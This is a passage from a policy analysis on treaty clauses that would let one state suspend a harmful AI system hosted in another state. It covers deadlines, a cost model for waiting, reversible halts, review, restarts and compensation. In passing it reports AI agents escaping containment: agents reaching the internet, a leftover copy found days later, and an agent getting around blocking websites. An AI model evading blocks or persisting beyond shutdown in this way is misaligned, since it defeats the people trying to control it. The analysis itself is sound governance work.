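| Panama | Receipt | 2 hours | Boarding, search and questioning |
| Marshall Islands | Acknowledgment | 4 hours | Boarding, search and questioning |
| Belize | Acknowledgment, due within 2 hours | 2 hours | After a failed second attempt at contact, a check of the ship's papers; if they confirm its nationality, a search |
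| Bahamas | Request | 2 hours | Nothing |

### How either side could misuse the clock

If the clock starts when B acknowledges the request, B can keep it from starting by not acknowledging. SUA and the Marshall Islands agreement both require an immediate acknowledgment, but neither has a rule for what happens if none comes. Panama's rule avoids this problem by counting from receipt, but it creates a smaller one because B can deny that the request arrived. A suspension clause should therefore count from delivery to B's registered contact point, where a computer issues a time-stamped receipt without waiting for an official.

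However, an automatic receipt does not mean that anyone has read the request. In urgent cases, the *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Cyprus* (2005) lets American officials make their request orally to the foreign minister, the ministry's permanent secretary or the ambassador in Washington. A suspension clause could require C to telephone a named official as well as file the request.

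B can also reply without deciding anything. An official could write "we are looking into it" after three hours and fifty minutes, and B could then argue that it had replied in time. Belize's agreement lets it ask for more information or more time, with no limit on how often. To prevent such delays, a clause should count only a decision as a reply and allow at most one extension of fixed length.

A formal refusal is harder to deal with than silence, because a deadline does nothing to prevent it. SUA and the agreements with the Marshall Islands, Belize and the Bahamas all let the flag state refuse. If a suspension clause does the same, B can prepare a refusal in advance and send it just before the deadline. The duty to give reasons makes an empty refusal more awkward, and the clause could also require a named official to sign it. But letting C ignore any refusal whose reasons it found weak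 would give C the decision.

B might also withdraw from the arrangement when it receives the request. States can withdraw their SUA notifications at any time, but ending the Panama arrangement requires six months' notice and ending the Belize agreement requires a year's. A suspension clause needs a notice period too, and a rule that withdrawal does not affect requests already made.

C could also cheat, by filing at three in the morning on a national holiday, sending fifty requests at once in the hope that B will miss one, or describing the machines so vaguely that B has nothing to check. The Cyprus agreement requires "sufficiently reliable information" behind each suspicion, and a similar rule could keep the clock from starting until a request is complete. A drafter could limit flooding with a cap like the one in the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, which allows at most 20 challenge inspections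 a year in any one country. C would then have to save its requests for serious cases.

### Why a data center is different from a ship

The boarding clauses are a good source of wording, but their periods of two and four hours suit a different situation. The clauses apply only beyond every state's territorial sea, so a flag state that stays silent does not let anyone onto its land. If B stayed silent, it would be accepting a measure inside its own borders, against a building that may also serve its banks and ministries.

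The navy is also already beside the ship and can search it as soon as the period ends, whereas C has nobody in B. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol of 2005 to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* records a declaration by Denmark that shows how little permission alone might achieve. When Denmark authorizes a boarding, it promises only not to complain that the other state has infringed its sovereignty, and it does not let that state take legal action on its behalf. If B's silence meant no more than that, the owner of the data center could still ignore C. B would therefore have to pass a law in advance requiring operators to carry out the suspension when the period ends.

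Flag states also have an easier task than B. Under SUA, the four hours are for confirming the ship's nationality, which an official can look up in a register. B has to find out whether particular machines are attacking hospitals, which may require engineers, records and the cooperation of a reluctant company.

A mistaken search delays a ship. SUA requires the flag state's separate permission to detain the ship, even when the search has found evidence. A suspension is more like detention, because it stops the system before B has confirmed anything.

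These differences are reasons to give B more time than a flag state gets. But a suspicious cargo usually does no more damage in the fourth hour than in the first, whereas an AI agent inside one hospital network may have spread to ten others by then.

### Deadlines in days for harm that spreads in minutes

The deadlines in MIRI's draft are longer: 24 hours to admit inspectors, 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain. Silence does not count as consent under any of them, and if the accused state misses the five-day deadline, the accuser can only turn to the Executive Council. Scher and colleagues shortened the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten days to five because digital developments spread quickly, and they say even five may be too long.

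The deadlines are reasonable for their own purpose, because a large training run takes weeks or months and a building full of chips is hard to move overnight. But they would be too long for the hospital case. If the number of infected systems doubles every two hours, it grows 4,096-fold in 24 hours, assuming C has that many systems left to infect. If it doubles every ten minutes, it grows 64-fold in an hour. The Australian agency that took almost 36 hours to begin dealing with OpenAI's email would barely have met the deadline for an acknowledgment.

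A shorter deadline can be worse because it gives B less time to find an error. How much time B should have depends on how fast the harm grows and how much damage a mistaken halt would do.

### A model of the best wait

The following model is original and its figures are invented. It balances the harm done while everyone waits against the cost of halting an innocent system. It uses six quantities:

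- T, the length of the timer in hours
- p, the probability that the alarm is true
- W, the cost of a wrongful suspension
- h, the harm per hour when the clock starts
- g, the hourly growth rate of that harm
- t, the average time B needs to check the request

We assume that B's checking time follows an exponential distribution, so B is equally likely to finish in the next minute however long it has already been working. The probability that it is still working after s hours is e^(−s/t). When B finishes, it halts the system if the alarm is true and refuses if it is false. If the timer runs out first, the halt goes ahead whether the alarm is true or false.

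A true alarm causes harm at a rate of h·e^(gs) per hour until B finishes or the timer runs out. A false alarm costs W, but only if the timer runs out before B finishes. The average total cost is therefore

E(T) = p ∫₀ᵀ h·e^(gs)·e^(−s/t) ds + (1 − p)·W·e^(−T/t)

Differentiating with respect to T gives

E′(T) = e^(−T/t) · [p·h·e^(gT) − (1 − p)·W/t]

Inside the brackets, p·h·e^(gT) is the expected harm from waiting a little longer, per hour, and (1 − p)·W/t is the expected saving from giving B that extra time to catch a false alarm. At first the saving is usually larger, so waiting is worthwhile. The harm keeps growing while the saving stays constant, and the best timer ends when the two are equal:

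T = (1/g) · ln[(1 − p)·W / (p·h·t)]

If the result is zero or negative, the system should be halted at once.

Suppose the alarm has a 30% chance of being true, the harm starts at $2 million an hour and doubles every two hours, and B needs six hours on average to check. Shutting down the whole building by mistake would cost $100 million. The saving from waiting is then 0.7 × $100 million ÷ 6, or about $11.7 million an hour. The expected harm starts at 0.3 × $2 million, or $0.6 million an hour, and reaches $11.7 million an hour after about 8.6 hours, which is the best timer. If C asks to shut down only one customer's machines and a mistake would cost $10 million, the best timer falls to about 1.9 hours.

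| Timer | Average cost if a wrongful halt costs $100 million | Average cost if it costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | $70 million | $7.0 million |
| 2 hours | $52 million | $6.5 million |
| 4 hours | $39 million | $7.1 million |
| 8.6 hours | $29 million | $13.9 million |
| 24 hours | $248 million | $247 million |

The ship-boarding periods work fairly well for the cheaper halt but are too short for halting the whole building. A day is far too long for both. In the $100 million case, the best timer is always about 4.3 times the harm's doubling time. That is 43 minutes if the harm doubles every ten minutes, which is hardly enough time for B to assemble its engineers. MIRI's 24 hours would be right if the harm doubled every 5.6 hours, and its five days would be right if the harm doubled about every 28 hours.

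Better evidence shortens the wait. If the two tests in the earlier example are independent, p is 91% and the formula gives no wait, even for the $100 million halt. If they share errors, p is 29% and the best timer is 8.7 hours.

A slower host should get a shorter timer, though this may seem unfair. If B needs 24 hours on average to check a request, the best timer for the building falls from 8.6 to 4.6 hours, because another hour of waiting is less likely to produce an answer. If B needs only two hours, the best timer rises to 11.7 hours. A treaty could encourage faster checks by giving more time to host states that show in exercises that they can investigate quickly.

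#### When the harm does not grow

If the harm stays at $2 million an hour, the comparison is the same in every hour, so a deadline of a fixed number of hours is never the right choice. Each hour of waiting costs $0.6 million and saves $11.7 million for the expensive halt or $1.2 million for the cheaper one. If waiting is worthwhile in the first hour, it is still worthwhile in the hundredth, so silence should never count as consent. If a wrongful halt costs less than about $5.1 million, waiting is not worthwhile and the system should be halted at once.

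This weakens the case for a timer in some emergencies. An agent that has locked one hospital's records may do steady damage without spreading, and under the model C should then either wait for B's answer or not wait at all. Even a growing attack eventually runs out of targets. In the $100 million example, the halt becomes worthwhile only when a real attack would be doing $39 million of harm an hour. If C's hospitals could never lose that much, then under the model C again should not use a timer.

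All of this assumes that B is investigating. If nobody has read the request, waiting cannot help catch an error, so there is no reason to delay. C cannot tell from silence whether B is investigating. A treaty could therefore set two deadlines, perhaps 30 minutes for an official to confirm that an investigation has begun and several hours for the decision. If nobody confirmed by the first deadline, the second would not apply.

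#### Where the model could mislead

The exponential assumption matters most for short timers. It implies that B finishes some checks within minutes, but a real investigation takes some minimum time. If every check took exactly six hours, a 1.9-hour timer would let the harm run for 1.9 hours and then trigger the halt before B could have found a mistake. With the same figures, it would be better to halt one customer's machines immediately and to wait the full six hours before shutting down the building.

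The model also assumes that B always reaches the right answer and that its silence is not evidence about whether the alarm is true. But B may be silent because it has found the agent and does not want to admit it. It is also hard to put a price on patients' lives, and C and B would probably choose very different figures for h and W. Since the parties cannot run this calculation during each emergency, a treaty can instead set a shorter waiting period for one customer's machines than for a whole building, and let C ask for the shorter one only if it shows that the harm is growing.

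### Slowing the system before stopping it

A clause could also reduce the conflict between speed and accuracy by applying a cheap, reversible measure immediately and keeping the timer for the full halt. In the table, even the best timer for the $10 million halt saves only about half a million dollars compared with acting at once, so a cheap, reversible measure hardly needs a waiting period.

One such measure is throttling, which leaves a system running but limits its speed or connections. Scher and colleagues would let their technical body restrict how fast chips run and how much data they exchange with the network, so that inspectors can distinguish permitted uses from banned training. In the hospital case, the data center's owner could let the suspected machines connect only to a short list of approved addresses. The customer's other work might slow down or partly fail, but the machines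 would stay on.

If throttling halves the harm per hour and lengthens its doubling time from two hours to four, the best timer for shutting down the whole building rises from 8.6 hours to about 21. The average cost falls from $29 million to about $9 million, before counting the cost of the throttling itself. Throttling would therefore be worthwhile if it cost less than about $20 million on average.

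Throttling may not work well. An agent can delete a hospital's backups with one short command, and a slow connection is enough to steal a password. Limiting chip speed would do little in those cases, so restricting connections is the better choice, as long as the agent has not already spread to machines that nobody suspects.

Belize's agreement grades its response differently, by increasing the intrusion as the silence continues. After a failed second attempt at contact, the navy may check the ship's papers, and it may search the ship only once they confirm that it is registered in Belize. The second attempt costs little and would catch an honest mistake, such as a request that went to the wrong desk. But the ship sails on unhindered until the boarding. A suspension clause could combine the two designs:

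> When a complete request is delivered, the operator shall immediately restrict the outside connections of the identified machines. The host state shall decide within the applicable period whether to lift the restriction, continue it or order a halt. If the period ends without a decision, the requesting state shall telephone the designated official. If it cannot reach that official within fifteen minutes, or receives no decision during the call, the operator shall halt the identified machines.

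Under this text, C would get some protection within minutes, and B would have time to investigate before anything stopped completely. B would have a reason to answer, because its data center would be running under restrictions until it did. In return, B would have to let C's request take effect before any official in B had reviewed it. C could exploit that by filing weak requests to slow a competitor's computers, so C would need evidence linking the harm to particular machines even to trigger the restriction.

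SUA offers a possible exception for the most urgent cases. Once a boarding is under way, officials may take further measures without the flag state's permission if lives are in imminent danger. C would want a similar exception so that it could halt the system without waiting for the deadline to pass. It could invoke that exception in almost every attack on hospitals, so a drafter might limit it to the identified machines and exclude the rest of the building.

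B could still refuse. If B lifted the restriction after an hour, C would lose its protection even if the attack continued. The treaty could keep the restriction in place for a few more hours after a refusal, long enough for C to send new evidence or ask someone else to review the decision.

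## How a suspension is limited, reviewed and reversed

Once B agrees to a halt or the timer runs out, the operator stops the machines. How soon the company in A and the data center's other customers get them back depends on how the operator stopped them, how long the order lasts, who can review it, and what has to happen before a restart.

### What a restart can restore

A halt is technically reversible if the operator can return the system to its earlier state, and practically reversible if the people who relied on the system also end up roughly where they would have been without the halt. If B's data center saves the state of a clinic's scheduling software and pauses it for a day, the software will resume exactly where it stopped, but a patient who missed an urgent appointment may not recover.

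The table runs from the most reversible measure to the least.

| Measure | How to undo it | What may be lost for good |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the machines' outside connections | Lift the restriction | Work that failed for lack of a connection |
| Block one agent's credentials | Reissue them | Tasks the agent left half done |
| Save the machines' state and pause them | Resume from the saved copy | Anything that had to happen during the pause |
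| Shut the machines down normally | Start them again | Unsaved work in memory |
| Cut the power without warning | Restore it and check for damage | Logs, corrupted files, sometimes hardware |
| Delete a model's weights or destroy chips | Retrain the model or buy new chips | The original model, if nobody kept a copy |

A suspension clause should expressly forbid the measures in the last row. Deletion is hard to verify and to undo. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models trained on users' pictures without proper consent. As Perez notes, such an order depends on the company's sworn statement, because weights are quick to copy and outsiders cannot easily confirm that they are gone. Deletion might therefore destroy the evidence without removing the danger.

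The right order also depends on what the machines do. In July 2013 a fire broke out in the lead locomotive of an oil train parked above Lac-Mégantic, in Quebec. Firefighters cut the locomotive's fuel and electrical power, as railway instructions directed, which left no engine running to supply the air brakes. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train without the air brakes. The train rolled into the town, where it derailed and burned, killing 47 people. An AI system that helps run a power grid could also be dangerous to stop abruptly, so B would first have to hand its work to people or to a simpler program. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez points out that the Act does not define that state.

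Economic damage can outlast a halt too. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order, but the department issued a second one with the same effect. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A small AI company in A might not survive six months without its only product, even if B returned every machine undamaged.

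Halting the agent cannot undo what it has already done, such as sending messages, making payments or changing records. Perez suggests limiting the damage by delaying irreversible steps, for example by holding a transfer before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable. C's hospitals could limit some of the damage themselves by keeping offline copies of patient records.

### Choosing the least damaging measure that works

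A drafter could adapt wording from WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)*. Under Article 43, a government's own health measures may not restrict travel and trade more than "reasonably available alternatives" that would protect health well enough. Article 17 requires the Director-General to consider the same limit before issuing recommendations. In a suspension clause, C would have to name the measure it wants and explain why the next milder one would fail.

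The operator could then proceed in this order:

1. Restrict the outside connections of the identified machines.
2. Copy the logs and the machines' state to storage that the agent cannot reach.
3. Block the agent's credentials, or pause it.
4. Check with C after a short interval, perhaps fifteen minutes, whether the break-in has stopped.
5. If it continues, pause all the machines the company rents, and shut down the building only if that fails too.

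The copy made in the second step preserves evidence that both sides will need later. Cutting the power first could corrupt the logs needed to judge whether C was right. But the copy may include the model's weights, which are probably the company's most valuable secret, and nobody can undo a leak. B's authority should therefore hold the copy under seal and give C only the records that concern the attack.

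The main drawback of going step by step is that each failed attempt warns the agent. The agent may then switch to another tool or start a copy elsewhere, much as the agent in the Medicare incident got around the websites that blocked it. If C can show that the agent has already evaded a block, the clause should let the operator skip the milder steps.

Some customers need protection whichever measure the operator uses. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption, such as enough to triage patients, authorize payments or maintain water supplies. Neither the AI laws in his survey nor existing rules on business continuity impose this duty. A treaty that allows B to shut down a whole building should impose it, because a shutdown to protect C's patients might otherwise endanger B's patients.

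### Orders that expire

A sunset clause ends a suspension on a set date unless someone renews it. Whoever wants the suspension to continue must justify it again, so the operator does not have to argue for ending it.

MIRI's draft (Scher et al.) places a sunset of this kind, a thirty-day limit, on the Director-General's emergency rule changes, but not on suspension orders. The limit covers changes to the training thresholds, the size of chip cluster that states must declare, and the boundaries of restricted research.

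The draft sets no such limit on pausing a training run, and a run found above the permitted thresholds may resume only with the Technical Body's approval. This fits MIRI's aim, since its researchers fear one dangerous training run more than the loss of many others. The rule would be a poor model for the hospital case, where most of the machines in B's building probably had nothing to do with the problem.

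Under Article 15, the WHO's temporary recommendations expire automatically after three months. The Director-General can extend them by up to three months at a time, but not beyond the second World Health Assembly after the emergency was declared. The Assembly meets every year, so this limit falls between about one and two years after the declaration. The 2014, 2022 and 2024 amendments left these periods unchanged, and WHO lists the amended text as current since September 19, 2025.

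The outer limit has been weaker in practice than it looks. The WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014 and was still extending temporary recommendations more than ten years later. It can also continue its advice as "standing recommendations". ASIL Insights (2024), a briefing series from the American Society of International Law, notes that the regulations set no time limit for these. The Director-General issued them for COVID-19 and mpox and chose the end dates himself.

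Article 43 of the International Health Regulations covers health measures that governments take on their own, such as closing a border. A government that turns travelers or goods away, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must generally send the WHO its health reasons within 48 hours of acting. It must review the measure within three months, and any affected country can request consultations. The WHO can ask the government to reconsider but cannot force it to, and the article does not make the measure expire automatically. Many governments that restricted travel in early 2020 did not report their measures as required, which suggests that a suspension clause needs an expiry date as well as a duty to give reasons.

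Three months would be far too long for a first order against a data center. A suspension clause might let the first order run for 72 hours, allow renewals of up to seven days each on current evidence, and set an outer limit of 60 days. The limit should apply to the incident, however C words its requests, because otherwise C could let one order expire and request a nearly identical one the next morning. Something similar happened in the American drilling case, where an appeals court held that the injunction covered only the moratorium it named, so the department had not violated it by issuing another.

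### Outside review and release on bond

A sunset does not help a wrongly suspended company on the first day, so the clause also needs a fast review. The EU's removal orders are subject to one, but the host state's own authority conducts it. If B ordered the halt, or allowed it by staying silent, A may want a judge from outside B.

The law of the sea has a procedure for reviewing and reversing the detention of ships. A coastal state that arrests a foreign ship for an offense such as illegal fishing must promptly release the ship and its crew once the owner posts a reasonable bond. If the coastal state allegedly fails to do so, Article 292 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets the flag state, or someone acting on its behalf, take the matter to a court.

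1. The two states have ten days from the detention to agree on a court.
2. If they don't agree, the flag state can apply to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, in Hamburg, or to a court that the detaining state has accepted.
3. The tribunal's rules require a hearing within 15 days of the application, with normally one day for each side.
4. The tribunal gives its judgment within 14 days of the end of the hearing.
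5. If it orders release, it sets the bond, and the detaining state must release the ship promptly once someone has posted it.

The tribunal can work this quickly because it decides only about release. The coastal state's courts still decide whether the crew broke the law, and the bond ensures there is money to pay any fine.

The *Volga* case began in February 2002, when Australia's navy arrested a Russian fishing vessel on suspicion of fishing illegally for toothfish near Australia's Heard Island. Australia demanded security of about 3.3 million Australian dollars for its release. One million of that was meant to ensure that the ship carried a working tracking device and obeyed conservation rules until the proceedings ended. Russia applied on December 2 to the tribunal, which ruled on December 23. It reduced the bond to 1.92 million dollars, roughly the value of the ship, its fuel and its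 equipment. It also held that a bond under the convention has to be purely financial, so Australia could not make release depend on the tracking device.

That last point would be a serious problem for a suspended AI service, because the technical conditions matter more than the money. A released ship usually poses little danger on its way home, but a released agent could go straight back to C's hospitals. A drafter who copies Article 292 should therefore allow both financial and technical conditions. The company might get its machines back if it keeps their connections restricted, sends its logs to B and has an engineer on call to stop them.

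These conditions would also affect the size of the bond. In the invented example used for the timer, harm starts at $2 million an hour and doubles every two hours. A bond would have to cover about $2.4 million of damage if B can stop a restarted agent within one hour, and about $40 million if it takes six. A company that installs a fast and reliable switch could therefore get its service back with a much smaller bond.

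Requiring a bond before lifting a suspension has limits. A large AI company could lose $40 million without changing its behavior, while a start-up with a better case might be unable to raise it. A bond also can't bring back a patient who dies because a suspension was lifted by mistake. Bonds would work best when the attack has stopped and the remaining dispute is about money or blame. Customers whose machines had nothing to do with the attack shouldn't have to post one.

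The tribunal can take about six weeks from detention to judgment, which is too slow for this purpose because most customers would have moved to another provider by then. The American kill-switch bill allows five days for reconsideration. Under a treaty, one judge with technical advisers could make a provisional decision within 48 hours, and a full panel could confirm or change it within the same five-day limit.

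### Who certifies that the fault is fixed

The company knows its system best, but it also has the most to gain from a restart. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet a day after the company had repaired its service and resumed the tests. If C had to approve the restart, C could keep a competitor's system off indefinitely. B's authority has fewer reasons to be biased in either direction, unless B's government uses the system. But the authority may not understand the repair.

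It would be reasonable for the company to propose a fix and for B's authority to certify it after outside experts test it. Neither the company nor C could choose those experts alone. C could see the results and object, but would have no veto. Current laws offer little guidance, since Perez found that none of the AI instruments he surveyed specifies who may authorize a return to service or on what evidence.

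Aviation has a more developed practice. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, and lifted the ban in November 2020, once they had specified the software changes and other corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. They had grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013, after two battery incidents, and let it fly again once operators had modified the battery system by an approved method. According to Perez, neither order set a date for the return or made it depend on finishing the accident investigation. Investigators were still looking for the cause of the battery failures when the 787 returned, with its batteries in steel enclosures designed to contain a fire. Similarly, B could certify that an agent can no longer reach the hospitals even if nobody yet knows why it attacked them.

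Under Article 27 of the health regulations, an infected ship or aircraft stops counting as affected when the port authority is satisfied that the control measures have been carried out effectively and that no condition on board could still pose a risk to public health. The first requirement is easy to adapt to AI systems, because an engineer can check that the company has changed its passwords and removed the agent's access. The second is much harder, because nobody can inspect a model's weights the way an official inspects a ship's hold.

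#### Dates, quiet periods and tests

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines when states should relax a treaty limit on the computing power used to train AI. Such a limit would last for years and cover whole countries, so Finke's answers do not transfer directly to an emergency halt, but the criteria are useful. Finke rates each possible condition for relaxing the limit on how accurately it tracks the danger, how easily states can verify it, how much sovereignty it leaves them and how well it has worked in earlier treaties.

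| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Progress in preparedness, such as safety research | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| A state's withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |

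Finke considers accuracy the most important criterion, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. A fixed date does badly on accuracy because the danger may be just as great when the date arrives. Developers can also prepare to race ahead on that day. Even so, Finke recommends that the agreement end after five years. Before then, a new organization would propose better conditions for relaxing the limit, and the deadline would force governments to decide on them. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

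An absence of incidents is a worse guide for a suspended system than Finke's rating would suggest. The agent cannot cause an incident while it is switched off, so a quiet week doesn't show what it would do after a restart, though it does suggest that C named the right machines. If the attack continues unchanged after the machines have stopped, C has probably named the wrong ones or missed other copies, and B should end the halt unless C has further evidence against those machines.

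Incident records become more useful if the restart is gradual. The company could first run the agent on a few machines with restricted connections, then add more if nothing goes wrong. Perez recounts that Anthropic's models came back in stages after the June order, once the government had validated the company's filter. But Finke warns that someone who wants the limits to stay could cause incidents on purpose. B should therefore confirm that the agent caused a new incident before halting the restart.

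Tests can miss weaknesses too. Finke describes a trial of safeguards against harmful requests, in which testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking an AI system. None of them got harmful answers in all ten test cases, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A certificate should therefore cover only a narrow question, such as whether the agent can still use the route by which it entered the hospitals, because no tester could honestly certify that the agent is safe in general.

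### When the time runs out before the fix

The 60 days may run out before anyone can certify a repair, for example because the company has gone bankrupt or its engineers still do not understand why the agent attacked the hospitals. If the suspension then expires, a dangerous system could restart. A much shorter deadline makes this more likely. OpenAI found its leftover copy nine days after stopping the tests, so a 72-hour order would have expired six days before the discovery. Expiry also lets anyone who can block a renewal end the suspension. On MIRI's two-member Council, the United States alone could do this for an American system.

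A known way to end a suspension may protect the company better than an end date does. The usual argument for an end date is that without one, a suspension becomes a ban that nobody agreed to. B accepted a temporary halt in an emergency. If the halt is open-ended, C has little reason to hurry its investigation, and the company may have to prove that its agent will never misbehave again, which is impossible. However, the 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months under an order with no end date, and the grounding never became a permanent ban because regulators worked out with Boeing what had to change.

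The machines and the agent can be suspended on different terms, though both sides of this argument tend to treat them as one thing. Once B has copied the evidence, the data center can wipe the machines and return them to ordinary use within days, even if nobody ever explains the attack. That would end most of the harm to other customers. The agent is software, and the company can keep it switched off while its engineers keep looking for the fault. So the suspension of the machines can have a short, strict sunset, while the agent's return depends on a certificate for somewhat longer.

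> A suspension shall end after 72 hours unless the review panel renews it on current evidence. Each renewal shall last no more than seven days. The operator shall return unaffected machines to service as soon as the host state has preserved the evidence. If a suspension ends before the host state has certified the repair, the operator may run the system only with restricted outside connections. All measures under this article shall end sixty days after the first order. Any further restriction shall rest on the host state's own law and be open to appeal in its courts.

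Under this text, a missed deadline or a deadlocked panel would leave the agent restricted, without unrestricted internet access, for the rest of the 60 days. After that, B would have to decide openly whether to ban the agent, and the company could challenge a ban in court. C would bear the remaining risk, because B might have no applicable law or might prefer to let the company keep running the agent. If the attack then resumed, C could make a new request based on the new harm, and the operator would already know which machines to stop.

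## Who pays for a wrongful suspension

Suppose B's data center halts the company's machines for 40 hours, and B's engineers then find that the attack on the hospitals came from somewhere else. The machines restart undamaged, but the company cannot recover the lost business. For illustration, assume that it loses $250,000 an hour, or $10 million in total. Shutting down the whole building for 40 hours would cost $100 million, or $2.5 million an hour: $250,000 each for the company and the data center's owner, and $2 million for the other customers, some of them in countries with no part in the dispute. These are the same totals used for the timer.

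Who should pay depends on what went wrong. C may have made a reasonable mistake, with all the evidence the treaty required. It may have been careless or dishonest, for example by leaving out logs that pointed to another data center. Or it may have been right about the attack, but the halt covered more machines or lasted longer than necessary.

If C was careless or dishonest, it should pay for the whole loss, because it could have avoided the loss by following the treaty. If an international body ordered the halt based on C's false evidence, the body could pay the company first and then recover the money from C.

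If C made a reasonable mistake, a treaty that requires only "reasonable grounds" might not class the halt as wrongful. The company also did nothing wrong, yet it lost $10 million to protect other people's patients. That is a good argument for spreading the loss among all the states that benefit from the clause.

When a halt is too broad, whoever caused the excess should pay, but only for the losses it added. C pays if it demanded a halt of the whole building without needing to, and B pays if C asked for a few machines and B's officials closed everything. The data center's owner pays if poor records made a narrow halt impossible. If the company's agent really was attacking the hospitals, the company has no claim for its own $10 million, but the owner and the other customers can claim their $90 million.

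The blame is not always so clear. The June order against Anthropic, for example, cut off far more users than it targeted. Perez cites a report that the company had 90 minutes to comply. One could blame the government for an order that nobody could carry out narrowly, or the company for lacking the controls to cut off only the targeted users. A treaty could settle this beforehand by requiring operators to be able to cut off one customer at a time, and by holding those without that ability liable for losses to users the order didn't target.

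### What existing treaties provide

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a warship board a foreign ship on certain suspicions, such as piracy. Under Article 110(3), if the suspicions prove unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify them, it must be compensated for any loss or damage, even if the warship's officers were not careless. The UN protocol on migrant smuggling, in a copy from the Nippon Foundation, has the same rule. Article 110(3) does not specify who pays, but the international lawyer Douglas Guilfoyle (2009), in *International responsibility and settlement of claims*, writes that the boarding state does, and that this debt to the ship is separate from the state's responsibility to the flag state. By analogy, C could owe the company money and also be responsible to B.

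The SUA protocol on ship searches goes further. Article 8bis(10), in the text from the Centre for International Law, makes states liable for damage attributable to them in two situations:

- The grounds for a measure prove unfounded, and the ship has done nothing to justify it.
- The measure is unlawful, or exceeds what was reasonably required "in light of available information".

The first test uses hindsight, so C would have to pay even after an honest mistake. The second depends partly on what C knew at the time, which is fairer when officials have to decide within hours how much to shut down. States must also provide "effective recourse", though the article does not define it. A flag state does not become liable merely by authorizing a boarding, and a suspension clause needs the same rule. If B had to pay whenever it agreed to a halt, it would refuse most requests.

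The condition that the ship did nothing to justify the measure would be hard to apply in a data center. An attacker may have hijacked an innocent customer's machine and launched the attack from it. The customer did nothing to justify the measure, but C had some grounds for it. A drafter should settle this case expressly, perhaps by requiring compensation unless the customer had ignored warnings about its security.

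Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, is much milder. A state that requests an inspection may have to bear some of the cost, but only if it abused its right to request one. The owner of the inspected factory has no claim under the article. This is tolerable for an inspection, which need not close the factory, but a suspension is meant to stop the business.

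The constitution of the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, does not provide for compensation. Under Article 34, a state may cut off private communications that appear dangerous to its security. Under Article 35, it may suspend its international service altogether if it immediately notifies the other members. Under Article 36, members accept no responsibility toward users, "particularly as regards claims for damages". B could exploit these articles by cutting the data center's international connections and calling this a telecommunications measure. A suspension clause should therefore require compensation whichever legal power B uses.

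MIRI's draft also provides no compensation for the victim. The Executive Council can penalize a state for an unjustified Protective Action, but none of the penalties that Scher and colleagues list would pay the owner of a wrecked data center.

| Rule | Reasonable mistake | Abuse | Excessive measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the sea, Article 110(3) | Ship receives compensation | Ship receives compensation | No separate rule |
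| SUA, Article 8bis(10) | Responsible state pays | Responsible state pays | Responsible state pays |
| Chemical weapons, Article IX | Accuser pays nothing | Accuser may bear some costs | No compensation rule |
| ITU, Articles 34–36 | Users receive nothing | Users receive nothing | Users receive nothing |
| MIRI, Articles XI–XII | No compensation | Penalties possible, no compensation | Penalties possible, no compensation |

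### What a tribunal awarded for the *Saiga*

The *Saiga* was an oil tanker registered in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. On October 27, 1997, it supplied three boats near a Guinean island. The next day, a Guinean patrol boat fired on it and arrested it for breaking customs law. Guinea unloaded the ship's cargo of about 4,941 tonnes of gas oil and convicted the ship's master. The tribunal in Hamburg ordered the ship's prompt release on a bond of $400,000, but Guinea kept it for almost three more months, until the end of February 1998.

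The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Summary of the Judgment of 1 July 1999* (1999) describes a second case, in which the judges decided by 18 votes to 2 that Guinea's arrest of a ship was unlawful. The ship had sold the fuel, as Guinea claimed, but Guinea had no right to apply its customs law that far from its coast. It had also used excessive force, and two people on board were badly hurt. Guinea pleaded necessity, a defense for states protecting an essential interest, but the judges rejected it because extending the customs law was not the only way to protect Guinea's tax revenue. C would face the same difficulty in pleading necessity if its hospitals could have blocked the attack themselves.

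The tribunal awarded $2,123,357 plus interest, 20 months after the arrest. The sum covered lost hire of the ship, the costs of its detention, the cargo, the detention of the captain and crew, and the injuries. The tribunal rejected Saint Vincent's claims for lost registration fees and its officials' time. For the violation of its rights as flag state, Saint Vincent received only a declaration that Guinea had acted wrongfully. On this model, the company in A could recover its lost revenue, and B might get no more than an official finding that C acted wrongfully.

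The ruling on who could claim matters even more for a data center. Guinea objected that many of the people affected were not citizens of Saint Vincent. The tribunal replied that a ship, everything on it and everyone with an interest in its operation form a unit, so the flag state can claim for all of them. Otherwise each person would have to seek help from their own government. Saint Vincent also did not have to go through Guinea's courts first, because Guinea had violated Saint Vincent's own rights. A treaty could treat a data center the same way and let B claim for all its customers, including those in third states.

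However, B is less reliable than a flag state at pursuing a claim, because B may have approved the halt itself. The sums would also be far larger. The company in the example loses more in nine hours than the whole award for a four-month detention.

### How liability changes the decision to ask

Negotiators might worry that if C has to pay for every mistake, it will hesitate to make justified requests. Suppose C thinks there is a 30% chance it has found the right machines. If it has, a halt would prevent $20 million of harm in C and $40 million in other countries that the agent would have attacked next. If it hasn't, the company loses $10 million.

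On average, the request prevents $18 million of harm (30% of $60 million) and causes $7 million of harm (70% of $10 million), so C ought to make it. But C's own patients and hospitals account for only $6 million of the expected benefit. With full liability, C would expect to pay $7 million to save $6 million, so it would not make the request.

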